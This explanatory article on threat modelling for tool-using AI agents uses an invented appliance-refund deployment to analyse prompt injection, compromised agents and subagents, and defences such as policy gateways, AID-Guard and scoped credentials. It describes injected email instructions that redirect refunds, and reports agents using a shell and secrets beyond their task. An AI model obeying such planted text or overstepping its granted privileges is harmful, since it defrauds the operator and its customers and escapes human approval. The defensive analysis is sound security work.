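# Threat modelling for AI agents that use tools

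## The parts of an agent deployment and what a threat model states

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, software trained to continue text, picks the steps toward a goal and other software carries them out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which produces text, images or video for people to use, from agents, which connect to other software and can act without a person stepping in. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that do things like query a database, send an email or make a payment. Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could use such a system against its owner, and which parts of the design would stop them.

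### How a tool call works

A language model can only produce text, so a program around it, called the host, carries out any actions. The host sends the model the user's request along with each available tool's name, purpose and arguments. When a tool would help, the model produces structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments, such as the order and amount for a refund. The host parses that text, checks it, runs the call and adds the result, also as text, to the model's next input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating state, which ends when the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

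*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including a simple lookup. A protected action is a tool call with an effect outside the agent that someone must authorise, such as a payment or a deletion. The distinction also matters to attackers. In the test environment built for *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), hostile text enters through the tools that read email, files and web pages, and the targets are the tools that send, delete or reconfigure.

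The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface for this exchange. A host application runs a separate client for each tool server and enforces consent and security policy, and every server offers its tools in the same format. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that server teams can therefore no longer rely on it to hold a session.

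### The refund deployment

An invented company makes the parts concrete. It sells kitchen appliances online, and its customer-support agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds.

| Part | What it does in the refund deployment |
|---|---|
| Model | Receives the conversation and proposes tool calls; an outside provider runs it |
| Middleware | Relays traffic between the agent, the model provider and the tools |
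| Plugins | Third-party code that connects the agent to orders, email and payments |
| Policy gateway | Checks each protected action against company policy before it takes effect; handles 40 checks a second |
| Human approval | A member of staff approves or refuses every refund above $500 |
| Queue | Stores authorised jobs until one of 600 workers takes them and carries them out |
| Credential issuer | Issues the credentials that workers present when they call a service |
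| Revocation list | Records credentials and permissions that the company has withdrawn before they expire |
| Backup | Copies the policy, revocation list, approval records and queue at 02:00 each night |

The gateway resembles the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that runs the policy check on a different host from the agent. The policy, the users' keys and the secrets for outside services are stored on the gateway's side, and the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite them. By default, the gateway refuses calls to any tool that the policy does not mention. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can therefore send the gateway any request, but cannot write a new rule or forge an approval.

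Verification here means any check that must succeed before a protected action can proceed, whether it concerns a credential, the policy, the revocation list or a person's approval. At 40 checks a second, one check for each of the 600 workers takes 15 seconds.

### The five statements of a threat model

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community project on software security, bases threat modelling on four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how its builders will respond, and whether that response was good enough. A written threat model answers the first two with statements that a reader can check. It names the assets to protect, the attackers, what those attackers hold, what the designers trust, and what they leave out of scope.

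Aljumaily and colleagues state all of this in half a page. Their assets are the tools that have side effects. Their attackers range from someone who plants a crude instruction to someone who fully controls the model, and each description implies what that attacker controls. The trusted components are the monitor that checks calls, its policy, the tool implementations, the component that tracks untrusted text, and the channel for human approval. Attacks on any of these are out of scope, as are denial of service and covert channels. These exclusions mean that the results no longer apply once an attacker controls, say, the approval channel. They don't imply that such an attack is unlikely.

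For the refund company, the assets are its money, its customers' data, its credentials and its ability to keep paying refunds. The attacker might be a fraudster who wants $620 for an order that never existed. How dangerous the fraudster is depends mostly on the third statement. A fraudster with just an email account can only write to the agent, but one who controls the middleware can change the amount after the model has produced it. The fraudster might instead control a plugin, a queue worker or a compromised agent, or have a stolen credential, an old backup or the means to flood the gateway. A compromised agent is one whose choices no longer serve the person or organisation it acts for.

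Security engineers classify the harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails if one customer's order history reaches another. Integrity fails if a refund goes to the wrong card or if the agent works from false information. For example, OWASP describes an attacker who plants incorrect refund policies in memory shared by several customer-service agents, so that all of them apply the false rule. Availability fails if honest customers cannot get refunds. Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. If a gateway cannot reach the revocation list, refusing every refund protects integrity but makes refunds unavailable, while allowing them keeps refunds available but puts integrity at risk.

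A trust boundary separates two parts of a system that the designers trust differently, so the receiving side must check data or requests that cross it. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for the security claims to hold. Authors disagree about whether it includes the model. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt, credential storage, and the software that runs tools, but also treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes only a trusted controller between the model's proposals and the tools.

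Much of the disagreement about what must be trusted goes away once the claim is explicit. If the claim is that no refund above $500 goes out without a person's approval, and the gateway enforces it, the claim holds whatever the model writes, so the model stays outside the trusted base. The claim that customers receive truthful answers depends on the model, so it puts the model inside the trusted base. The claim that every refund matches a real order also requires trusting the orders database, which is easy to forget. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, similarly warns that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

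Least privilege means that each component gets only the authority its task needs. The email plugin needs no access to payments, and the orders plugin needs to read orders but not change them. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent by its model, tools, environment and privileges, and attributes the risk to privileges that exceed what the task requires. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 a command shell for a task that needed only file reading and writing, and the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. When secrets were stored in the machine's environment variables, the agent accessed them in all ten. Ten runs cannot establish a rate for other agents, but they show that an agent can use authority its task does not need, sometimes with no attacker involved.

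### Why the model's output is only a request

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer's complaint email might include an instruction to refund a different order as well. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, attributes the weakness to the way models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the company's instructions from the customer's words. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, until developers adopted queries that keep data and commands apart. David C thinks it is quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

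The post's term for the language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but with a language model the designer has to assume that some tricks will work and limit their effects.

Defences inside the prompt reduce how often a model obeys an attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open-weights models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, through 156 attack episodes for each defence. With a warning in the prompt, the smaller model obeyed the attacker in 65% of episodes, down from 67%, and the larger one in 55%, down from 86%. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector cut the figures to 12% and 0%. In the runs with a rule-based monitor outside the model, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the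 monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. On the larger model, marking and detection let less through than the monitor did.

That result would favour the prompt defences if attackers never changed their wording, as was the case in the test. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A monitor that checks a tool call against a rule gives the same answer however persuasive the email was. Both models in the test are also far smaller than the ones companies now deploy, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey.

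*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives a further reason, which better training would not remove: a model cannot verify from content alone whether a claim of authority in that content is genuine. The sentence "the manager has already approved this" reads the same whoever wrote it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision and require the system to decide each call at the moment of use. In the refund deployment, the gateway itself checks who is asking, under which permission, and whether an approval exists, and ignores any statement from the model that the refund has been approved.

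The remaining risk is a request that satisfies every rule and is still wrong. The external monitor in *Instruction Self-Arbitration* rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was deleted in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 trials where the agent acted as a deputy with valid authority, a deletion within the permitted scope went ahead. At the refund company, someone could similarly email the agent and persuade it to refund $480 on a genuine order for a kettle that works. The amount is below $500 and the order exists, and the gateway can't use rules about amounts and cards to check whether the kettle is broken.

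One rule of thumb narrows this remainder by reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes. David C takes the rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After the agent reads a customer's email, it may request only what that customer could, including a refund on their own order to the card that paid for it.

### A $620 refund from the first email to the backup

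A customer emails to say that a $620 espresso machine arrived with a cracked boiler and asks for a refund. When the email plugin fetches the message, untrusted text crosses the first trust boundary and enters the agent's context. No filter at this point can guarantee that the text is harmless, so the most important checks must come later, on the agent's tool calls.

The middleware relays the conversation, including the customer's name and complaint, to the model provider outside the company. It then returns what it presents as the model's answer, and the company cannot tell from the text alone whether the middleware altered it.

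The answer includes a proposed order lookup, and the orders plugin returns a record of one espresso machine, bought for $620 with one card. A lookup changes nothing outside the agent, so it is not a protected action, although Surapani and colleagues would check it too because it discloses data. The record starts in the company's own database but passes through third-party code, so the plugin's reply is another boundary.

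The model proposes a refund of $620 on that order to that card. Every step so far has moved only text, but software beyond the boundary between the agent and the policy gateway can move money. The gateway compares the amount and the card with an order record that it fetches itself, confirms that the order has no earlier refund, and checks the revocation list to see whether the agent's permission is still valid. Because $620 is above $500, the gateway holds the call and asks for approval.

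The request crosses from software to a person when the gateway sends a support manager the order number, amount and card, without the model's account of the case. The manager's approval covers only that payment. The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool invocation, and leaves the form of that control to each application. The company's $500 threshold is a compromise between that advice and the number of refunds its staff can read carefully.

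The gateway then stores the refund as a job in the queue, and one of the 600 workers takes it, perhaps a second later or, on a bad day, several hours later. In that interval someone with access to the queue could alter the job, or the company could withdraw the permission behind it, so the gateway and the worker are separated by a boundary in time as well as in software. The worker obtains a credential from the issuer and sends it with the payment request to the payments plugin, which passes both on to the payment company. The payment company receives a valid credential and an amount, but has no record of the email, the policy or the manager.

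The result comes back as text, and the model drafts a confirmation email. Sending it has an effect outside the agent, so the email goes through the gateway too.

At 02:00 the backup copies the policy, the revocation list, the approval records and the queue. If the company restores that copy, old permissions return to the live system. An approval that the manager gave at 01:50 and a worker used at 02:10 would appear unused.

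## Which attackers published threat models include and leave out

The fraudster who wants $620 could attack the refund deployment from many positions, and researchers have studied some more than others. The main published threat models describe in detail how an attacker can put hostile text in front of a model. They include little about an attacker who controls a queue worker, benefits from an old backup or floods the gateway with requests.

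### How the sources divide attackers

Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes by what they control. An external attacker has no special access and writes to the agent as any user would. A malicious content provider controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or a PDF, and may never use the agent. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component the agent depends on, for example by publishing a calculator plugin that misbehaves only after a particular prompt. An insider can change the agent's configuration, prompts and secrets. The last class is someone who takes over an outside service, such as the agent's email account, and abuses the agent's trust in it. The classes overlap. For example, a customer who hides instructions in a complaint email is both an external attacker and a malicious content provider.

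*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker's position is external, semi-trusted (such as a malicious user with a legitimate account) or in the supply chain. Knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs, to knowing the architecture, to having full access. The goal is to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Persistence is either a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

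The axes matter because an attacker in one position can carry out very different attacks. A plugin developer might want one fraudulent refund, which the company could catch by reconciling its payments. The same developer might instead copy order histories for six months, which no payment record would reveal. Chu also lists six actors whose honesty a design might depend on: developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor and environment. Chu calls any defence unsound if it assumes all six are honest.

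Surapani and colleagues follow the chain of authority from the user through the operator and the agents to the tool. Their attacker may be a user who asks for more than they are entitled to, someone who controls the content that a tool returns, a compromised sub-agent, a tool provider who misdescribes a tool, an insider who issues overly broad credentials, or a network attacker who intercepts or replays calls. The network attacker is the closest match to compromised middleware, but encryption between two machines stops a network attacker and not middleware that the company itself has placed between them.

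Each cell below gives the nearest class in each source. Some of the matches are loose.

| Attacker at the refund company | Dehghantanha | Chu | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who writes to the agent | External attacker or content provider | User or environment | Malicious user, or controller of tool content |
| Plugin developer | Supply-chain attacker | Supply-chain actor | Malicious tool provider |
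| Whoever controls the middleware | Compromised service | Supply-chain actor | Network attacker, in part |
| Employee who sets permissions | Insider | Operator | Insider |
| Another agent | None | Peer agent | Compromised sub-agent |
| Thief with a stolen credential | None | None | Network attacker, in part |
| Whoever controls a queue worker | None | None | None |
| Beneficiary of a restored backup | None | None | None |
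| Someone who floods the gateway | External attacker | User | None |

An insider could take over a worker or restore a backup. But a designer who works from these lists would ask what the insider can configure, and might overlook what a worker can do with a job the gateway has already authorised.

OWASP organises its material by threat, and the Cloud Security Alliance organises its by layer. The OWASP guide lists fifteen threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse, resource overload and overwhelming the people who approve actions. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) is a shorter list, from goal hijacking to rogue agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO (2025) divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model to the surrounding ecosystem of agents, and analysts look for threats within and between layers. All three are useful as reminders,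 but the designer still has to work out who the attacker is, since "tool misuse" could be the work of a customer, a plugin developer or whoever runs the middleware.

Chu has a similar complaint about sorting by type of attack. Two real incidents fall under insecure plugin design in OWASP's older list for language models. In one, a tool server leaked users' email by sending hidden copies. In the other, a project file could make GitHub Copilot run code. According to Chu, checking what the operator installs would address the email leak, while the Copilot flaw calls for isolating what tools return.

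Chu's own scheme has seven layers, and the survey includes a proof that a control that reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not apply to the many attacks that cross layers. For example, a hostile email that passes a text filter still has to produce a refund request, which the gateway can compare with the order record.

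### Whether agents need a category of their own

STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of harm: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system's components, data flows and trust boundaries, then checks whether each harm is possible at each point. At the refund company, spoofing would be an email that appears to come from a support manager, and tampering would be middleware that changes $62 to $620. Repudiation would be someone denying an action that the records cannot prove, such as a manager who denies having given an approval. Elevation of privilege would be a customer getting the agent to refund a stranger's order.

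Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASTRIDE* that STRIDE is not enough for agents because it depends on manual inspection by experts and has no natural place for attacks that work through a model's instructions, memory or reasoning. As a result, they say, a team may notice such attacks only late in development. They add an "A" to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in what the model reads or remembers), subversion of the model's reasoning, and unsafe tool calls. They also automate the analysis with models that read an architecture diagram and list its threats.

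The paper's evidence supports the automation better than it supports the new category. The paper reports training losses and example predictions for models trained on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with the threats already labelled. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. The model therefore learned the labels, although the losses also showed signs of overfitting. These results do not show that an analyst using ordinary STRIDE would have missed the same threats.

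The opposing view is that ordinary methods suffice once the diagram marks the model as untrusted. Goel comes close to this view, blaming excessive privileges more than new kinds of vulnerability. On this view, prompt injection needs no category of its own. An email that falsely claims a manager's authority is spoofing, and if the agent acts on it, the customer has gained privileges. In both cases the analyst would put a check between the model and the payment, where the refund company has its gateway.

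Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the security principles they apply is new, but they identify a problem that STRIDE does not resolve. An analyst can recognise elevation of privilege only if someone has written down what the privileges are. A person who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the model to decide which operations that goal requires. Common permission formats can specify that an agent may send email, but not to whom or for what purpose.

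The ordinary method seems sufficient for deciding where the checks should go, but not for deciding what they should permit. Adding a category doesn't fix that, though it may help a team that would otherwise draw the model as a trusted component, which is an easy mistake to make.

Ordinary STRIDE is arguably the better guide for queue workers, backups and overload, because an analyst who checks the gateway for all six harms will consider denial of service. Chu treats attacks on availability as rare because agentic systems are "seldom primary DoS targets". That may be true of attacks so far, but an attacker who wants to stop refunds can overload the gateway instead of the agent, since the gateway is slower and every refund depends on it.

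### What the assumptions leave out

Goel assumes that the infrastructure, including virtual machines, APIs and workflows, works as designed, and that attackers influence the agent only through what it reads. These assumptions suit a study of over-privileged agents.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, allow for a stronger attacker. They propose a security layer around the agent, with three adapters through which all traffic to the model, the tools and stored data must pass. A permission takes effect only if every party has granted it:

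S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the developer allows, S_ops what the operator allows and S_ctx what the current context allows. If the developer of the refund agent allows refunds and emails, and the operator allows refunds and deletions, the agent can at most issue refunds. A careless operator therefore cannot grant permissions that the developer did not.

Their attacker can inject text, poison memory, supply a malicious tool, steal API keys, replay old credentials and publish plugins that understate their permissions. The guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot do any of the following:

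- forge a digital signature or extract the private keys;
- alter the rules that the operating system enforces on each tool;
- obtain the signing key of the registry that issues agent identities;
- reach the model, the tools or stored data except through the adapters.

Zou and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system is responsible for meeting the last condition, and that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps a spare credential or direct access to files. They argue for their guarantees from the system's design and leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

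Suppose an attacker controls one of the refund company's 600 workers. A manager has approved $620 to one card, the gateway has stored the job, and the worker changes the card number before it calls the payments plugin. Goel's assumption rules this out, because a worker that functions as designed carries out the job it received. Under AgentKernel, if workers call the payments plugin directly, the call bypasses the adapters and the guarantees do not apply. If an adapter does handle the call, it can refuse anything outside the worker's permission, but a general permission to issue refunds also covers a refund to the wrong card.

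Restoring a backup can undo a revocation even when the backup software and the gateway both work as designed. Suppose the company revokes a plugin's permission at 09:00, loses a disk at 11:00 and restores the copy from 02:00. The restored revocation list does not include the plugin, so the gateway accepts its permission again. Goel's assumption does not strictly exclude this failure, but it gives an analyst no reason to look for it. AgentKernel's conditions also hold, since nobody forged a signature or bypassed an adapter. Zou and colleagues do not list restored state among the attacker's powers or among the risks that they say remain.

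The gateway's capacity presents a similar problem. If an attacker causes 80 checks a second for one minute, twice what the gateway can handle, 2,400 requests are left waiting, and a customer who joins the back of that queue waits a minute. This happens even though the gateway is running at its full rated speed, as designed. The delay is more serious when nobody can bypass the boundary, because honest refunds have no other route. If staff switch off the checks to clear the backlog, they create the bypass that Zou and colleagues assume does not exist, and the attacker defeats the boundary without having to breach it.

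The remaining exclusions are narrower. Surapani and colleagues leave out tampering with model weights, attacks during training and hardware compromise, except where these directly affect authorisation. Their six threats do not include denial of service. Zou and colleagues leave out physical attacks, side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use) and a compromised host operating system. They also classify poor decisions that comply with policy as reliability problems. The $480 refund for a working kettle would probably count as one, even though the company still loses the money.

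### How far researchers have tested the defences

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, counted how often researchers have tested a defence against the attack it is supposed to stop. They screened 186 sources available by July 2026 and kept 98, including peer-reviewed papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports. In these they identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 distinct safeguards. Two attacks count separately only if they work in materially different ways, so the same injected instruction in an email and on a web page may count once.

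The main result concerns 660 pairs, each made up of an attack and a safeguard that a source explicitly connected. For each pair, the team noted whether anyone had tested the safeguard against that attack and, if so, how well it worked.

| Result | Pairs | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 | Deals with the core mechanism and leaves little attack success under the tested conditions |
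| Partial | 107 | Reduces success or harm meaningfully, but leaves important gaps |
| Limited | 139 | Weak, indirect, brittle or dependent on special assumptions |
| Not evaluated | 382 | No test against that attack |

Researchers had tested 278 of the 660 pairs, or 42%. The 32 strong results are 11.5% of the tested pairs and just under 5% of all pairs. One pair rated limited involved a filter meant to catch hostile instructions in a tool's description. Another involved a filter that looks for unusual text, which researchers had tested against their own attack on retrieved documents.

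The reliability of these numbers depends partly on the coding. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks, with only 164 in common. They put 79% of the shared attacks in the same class. They agreed on what type of control a safeguard was 69% of the time, and on which part of the system enforces it 41% of the time. A further review of the source documents settled the differences. The published agreement figures do not cover the ratings of strong, partial and limited, so it is hard to know whether another team would also have arrived at 32.

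Some limits would remain even if the coding were perfect. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the counts reflect what researchers wrote about, not how common or dangerous an attack is, and that several attacks from one source are not independent observations. An untested safeguard may work well. The test results are probably also biased by who does the testing, because people who publish a new attack tend to include defences that fail against it, and people who publish a new defence tend to choose attacks that it stops. A rating for one safeguard against one attack is also weak evidence of how well several safeguards work together, which is how a company would use them. For example, a text filter with limited coverage may be acceptable in front of a gateway that checks every refund.

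The counts by type of safeguard are more relevant to workers and backups. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 try to prevent an attack, 141 to detect it and 48 to contain it. Only 14 repair damaged state, and 2 support recovery. The boundaries between types are blurred, since the definition of recovery includes audit trails while the results count audit logging as detection. Repair and recovery together make up only 16 safeguards, or 3.5%. A company that wants to know how to restore a revocation list safely would find very little in this literature.

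Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found a similar imbalance using a different method. They reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 11 test suites and at 22 of the studies, which ran attacks and released code, prompts or data. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on a single agent through prompts, memory and tools. Attacks that persist, unfold over a long period or involve several agents received less attention. Ten of the 11 test suites came from studies already in the group of 22, so the suites add little separate evidence. Baek and colleagues caution that the gaps they found may not extend to research outside the studies they selected.

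Among 116 papers up to April 2026, Chu found no test suite that covers attacks planted in one session and triggered in a later one, or attacks that lie dormant in the model itself. Only one person coded those papers, and all three reviews draw on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The gap still matters for the refund company, where a worker may carry out a job several hours after the conversation has ended.

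## When the agent itself is compromised

Most published tests concern an agent that requests something it should not. This can happen because someone plants text in what the agent reads, because someone takes over its process or one of its subagents, or because the agent goes beyond its task without any outside attacker. In all three cases, the gateway receives a well-formed tool call.

### Three routes to the same request

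An attacker needs the least access to inject text. At the refund company, the attacker only has to send an email, but the attack fails unless the model follows the instructions in it.

An attacker who has hijacked the agent's process can submit any request without persuading the model. An attacker can also take over a subagent, which does part of a task for another agent. Suppose the refund agent gives long complaint threads to a subagent to summarise. An attacker who controls the subagent can put instructions in the summary, which the refund agent may be designed to trust more than a customer's email. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that the risk grows as agents from different organisations work together, because one agent can impersonate another.

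An agent can also exceed its task unprompted. If it is told to close every complaint within an hour, it may issue refunds in cases it should have passed to staff.

The gateway can treat all of these alike because its decision doesn't depend on why the agent made the request. A request to send $450 to an unknown account contains the same fields in each case, and the gateway only has to check whether someone authorized to approve that payment has done so.

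The people who clean up after a compromise need to know how it happened. The gateway's records are the best place to start, since the agent cannot alter them. After an injection, they must find the email that carried it and every conversation or memory that contains its text, because restarting the agent achieves little while the email is still in the inbox. After a hijacking, they cannot trust logs that the agent's machine wrote, and they must rebuild the machine and revoke every credential the process could reach. If there was no attacker, the same model with the same instructions may do the same thing again, so the repair has to change the instructions, the permissions or the model.

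### How AID-Guard ties an approval to one effect

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, assume the worst version of this attacker, one who controls the agent and all its subagents, can propose any valid operation, and may hold a compromised user's ordinary credentials. The attacker can also replay old messages, race requests against each other, crash processes and suppress replies from the provider, which is the outside service that carries out the action, such as the payment company.

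In return, the design trusts four things:

- the screen on which a person reviews and signs an approval, and the signing key;
- the software that rebuilds each request and looks up who is asking, under which policy;
- the database that records current permissions, and its clock;
- the component that holds the provider's credentials and sends the final request.

Every route to a protected action must also pass through that last component. The prototype checks a list of 39 routes and related items that the system's maintainer registered, so it misses any route the maintainer forgot to register.

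Applied to the $620 refund for the espresso machine, the protocol works as follows.

1. **Approval.** The review screen shows the support manager the order, amount and card, and the manager signs those exact values.
2. **Standard form.** Trusted software rebuilds the agent's request in a fixed format, rejects unknown fields and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the content. Spacing and field order do not affect the digest, but changing one digit of the card number does. Each value that matters for security must come from the approval or from a verified source, so a card number that appears only in an email does not qualify.
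3. **Binding.** The database ties the request to a single transaction.
4. **Issue.** The database sets aside the approval's one permitted use and issues a credential for this request alone, which works only with a private key that its rightful user holds.
5. **Claim.** The component that holds the payment credentials marks the new credential as claimed. Only one such change can succeed, so two processes that race with the same credential cannot both proceed.
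6. **Commit.** Just before payment, the system confirms that the request is still the one the manager approved. Where the approval depends on the state of a record at the provider, the provider must confirm that the record has not changed.

The system repeats its checks on permissions and policy along the way, because either may change after the manager signs.

A correct request can still do harm if it takes effect twice. Suppose the payment company pays the $620 but the connection drops before its reply arrives. If the refund company assumes the payment failed and sends another request, the customer receives $1,240. Many payment companies offer idempotency keys, which are labels that make a request repeated with the same key return the original result instead of paying again. A replacement request with a new key still counts as a new payment.

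AID-Guard therefore treats the approval's one use as spent for as long as the outcome is unknown. It first asks the provider what happened to the original request. If the provider did not pay, it must close that request permanently, so that a delayed copy fails on arrival. Tong and colleagues call this a delivery fence. Only then can the system either free the use or transfer it to exactly one replacement. They state the resulting property as

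|E_R(r)| ≤ 1

where r is the reserved use and E_R(r) is the set of effects charged to it, including any from a replacement. If a provider cannot close a request permanently, AID-Guard permits neither a retry nor a replacement, and someone must find out what happened. An honest customer may wait longer as a result, but the company does not pay twice.

### What the tests of AID-Guard establish

Tong and colleagues tested the payment side in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 trials ended as they had predicted. In 30 more trials, they cancelled an existing payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected a late attempt to complete it, and sent one replacement. They then made a confirmation and a cancellation arrive together 30 times, and Stripe cancelled the payment every time. No trial produced a duplicate payment.

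It is less clear how much AID-Guard itself contributed to this. In a separate test with a simulated provider, Tong and colleagues switched off the single-use rule and the delivery fence one at a time. This caused no extra payments, because the provider's own protections caught the repeats. They caution that this does not make either control unnecessary. Switching off the comparison at commit did let altered requests through.

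The agent evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. The table compares AID-Guard with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt.

| Test | No protection | Spotlighting | AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, DeepSeek V4 Flash reading planted text | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
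| Harmful effects, Qwen3 Max told outright to make the attacker's calls | 42 of 44 | 29 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Harmful effects, attacker's calls submitted without a model | 44 of 44 | Not tested | 0 of 44 |

Against ordinary planted text, Spotlighting did as well as AID-Guard without reducing the number of tasks completed. AID-Guard did better when the model cooperated with the attacker or the attacker bypassed the model, as someone who has hijacked the agent could do. It also allowed all 44 legitimate requests that the researchers submitted the same way.

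The zeros depend on a generous assumption, however, because the list of approved actions came from the benchmark's own reference solutions and AID-Guard could refuse anything not on it. Tong and colleagues say that the experiment tests enforcement of a correct approval and leaves open how to write one. Even with this list, DeepSeek completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Of the 38 failures that occurred only with protection, 33 involved an approved function with arguments that did not match.

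A looser rule, which approved types of value instead of exact values and allowed three uses, raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. None of the 864 attack episodes in that experiment caused harm. But DeepSeek completed 20 tasks in the first run and 12 in the second under the same exact rule, so part of these gains may be chance. Exact matching should suit refunds better than most tasks, because an order, an amount and a card leave little room for harmless variation.

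The prototype took a median of 6.8 seconds per action, compared with 2.9 seconds without the checks. It ran on one trusted machine with synthetic credentials, and its security arguments are proof sketches backed by searches of small models of the protocol. In a production system, the maintainer would have to list many more routes.

### The same request under broad and narrow authority

AID-Guard combines many controls. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates one of them, a credential limited to the actions and resources that a task needs. Running an agent once with a broad credential and once with a narrow one could give a misleading comparison, because models vary between runs. The agent might try to delete a file in one run and only read it in the other, and the credential would seem to have caused the difference.

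Hagverdiyev lets the model choose a request once, after it has read the hostile text. The test software keeps the action, resource and arguments fixed, restores the tools to their earlier state, and submits the identical request under four conditions. One condition uses a broad bearer token, which works for whoever presents it and here permits any action. The other three limit the request to the task's scope. Of these, one uses an ordinary token, one also requires proof of a private key, and one leaves the decision to a separate policy program.

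The study records two events for each request q, task t and condition p, where I_t is the set of requests that the task permits:

C(q, t) = 1 if q is not in I_t, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the tool executes q under p, and 0 otherwise

Giving an agent a narrower credential can change the consequences of a compromise but not the compromise itself, because the model has already selected an action before the credential takes effect.

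Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each went through 128 scenarios ten times. The scenarios involved files, calendars, mail and payments. After reading hostile text, the models made 6,374 valid decisions, 2,054 of which were outside the task.

| Condition | Out-of-scope requests | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | 2,054 | 1,649 |
| Each of the three scoped conditions | 2,054 | 0 |

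With the broad token, harmful execution ranged from 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another 405 out-of-scope requests failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrow scope. None of the conditions refused a permitted request. The private key and the policy program added no measurable protection over scope alone, but these scenarios barely tested them because none involved a stolen credential.

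As Hagverdiyev points out, a correctly enforced scope should produce zero. The result is better evidence of how much damage a broad credential would have allowed than of how hard the scope was to defeat. The researchers wrote the scopes by hand, so the study does not test whether a company could derive them from a customer's request. It also does not measure whether the agents finished their tasks. After a refusal, between 54% and 100% of attempts continued safely, depending mostly on the model, but an attempt that continues safely can still end in a wrong answer.

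Larger models may behave differently. Hagverdiyev's incomplete trial with models hosted by outside providers yielded no valid decision in which the model left its task, so it could not test the scope. In a small extension on six AgentDojo tasks, 11 attacks succeeded in 24 runs with broad authority and none in 24 runs with a narrow scope. One of the six tasks was a refund, but the agent neither reached the planted text in that task nor completed it.

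### A $450 refund to a new account

Suppose a fraudster learns the order number of a customer who bought a $450 stand mixer. The fraudster emails as that customer and says the card is closed. The email also includes instructions for the agent to send the money to a new account and describe that account as verified, which the model follows.

The request is below the $500 threshold, so no manager sees it. The gateway fetches the order record, finds that the new account did not pay for the mixer, and refuses. It ignores the claim that the account is verified. A genuine customer whose card has been closed would get the same refusal, so staff need a way to confirm the customer's identity outside the email conversation.

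The kind of scoped credential that Hagverdiyev tested might not have stopped this request. If the credential permits refunds on this order, the action and the resource are both in scope, and the new account is only an argument to the refund call. The table shows how the company's checks would handle four requests from a compromised agent, including this one.

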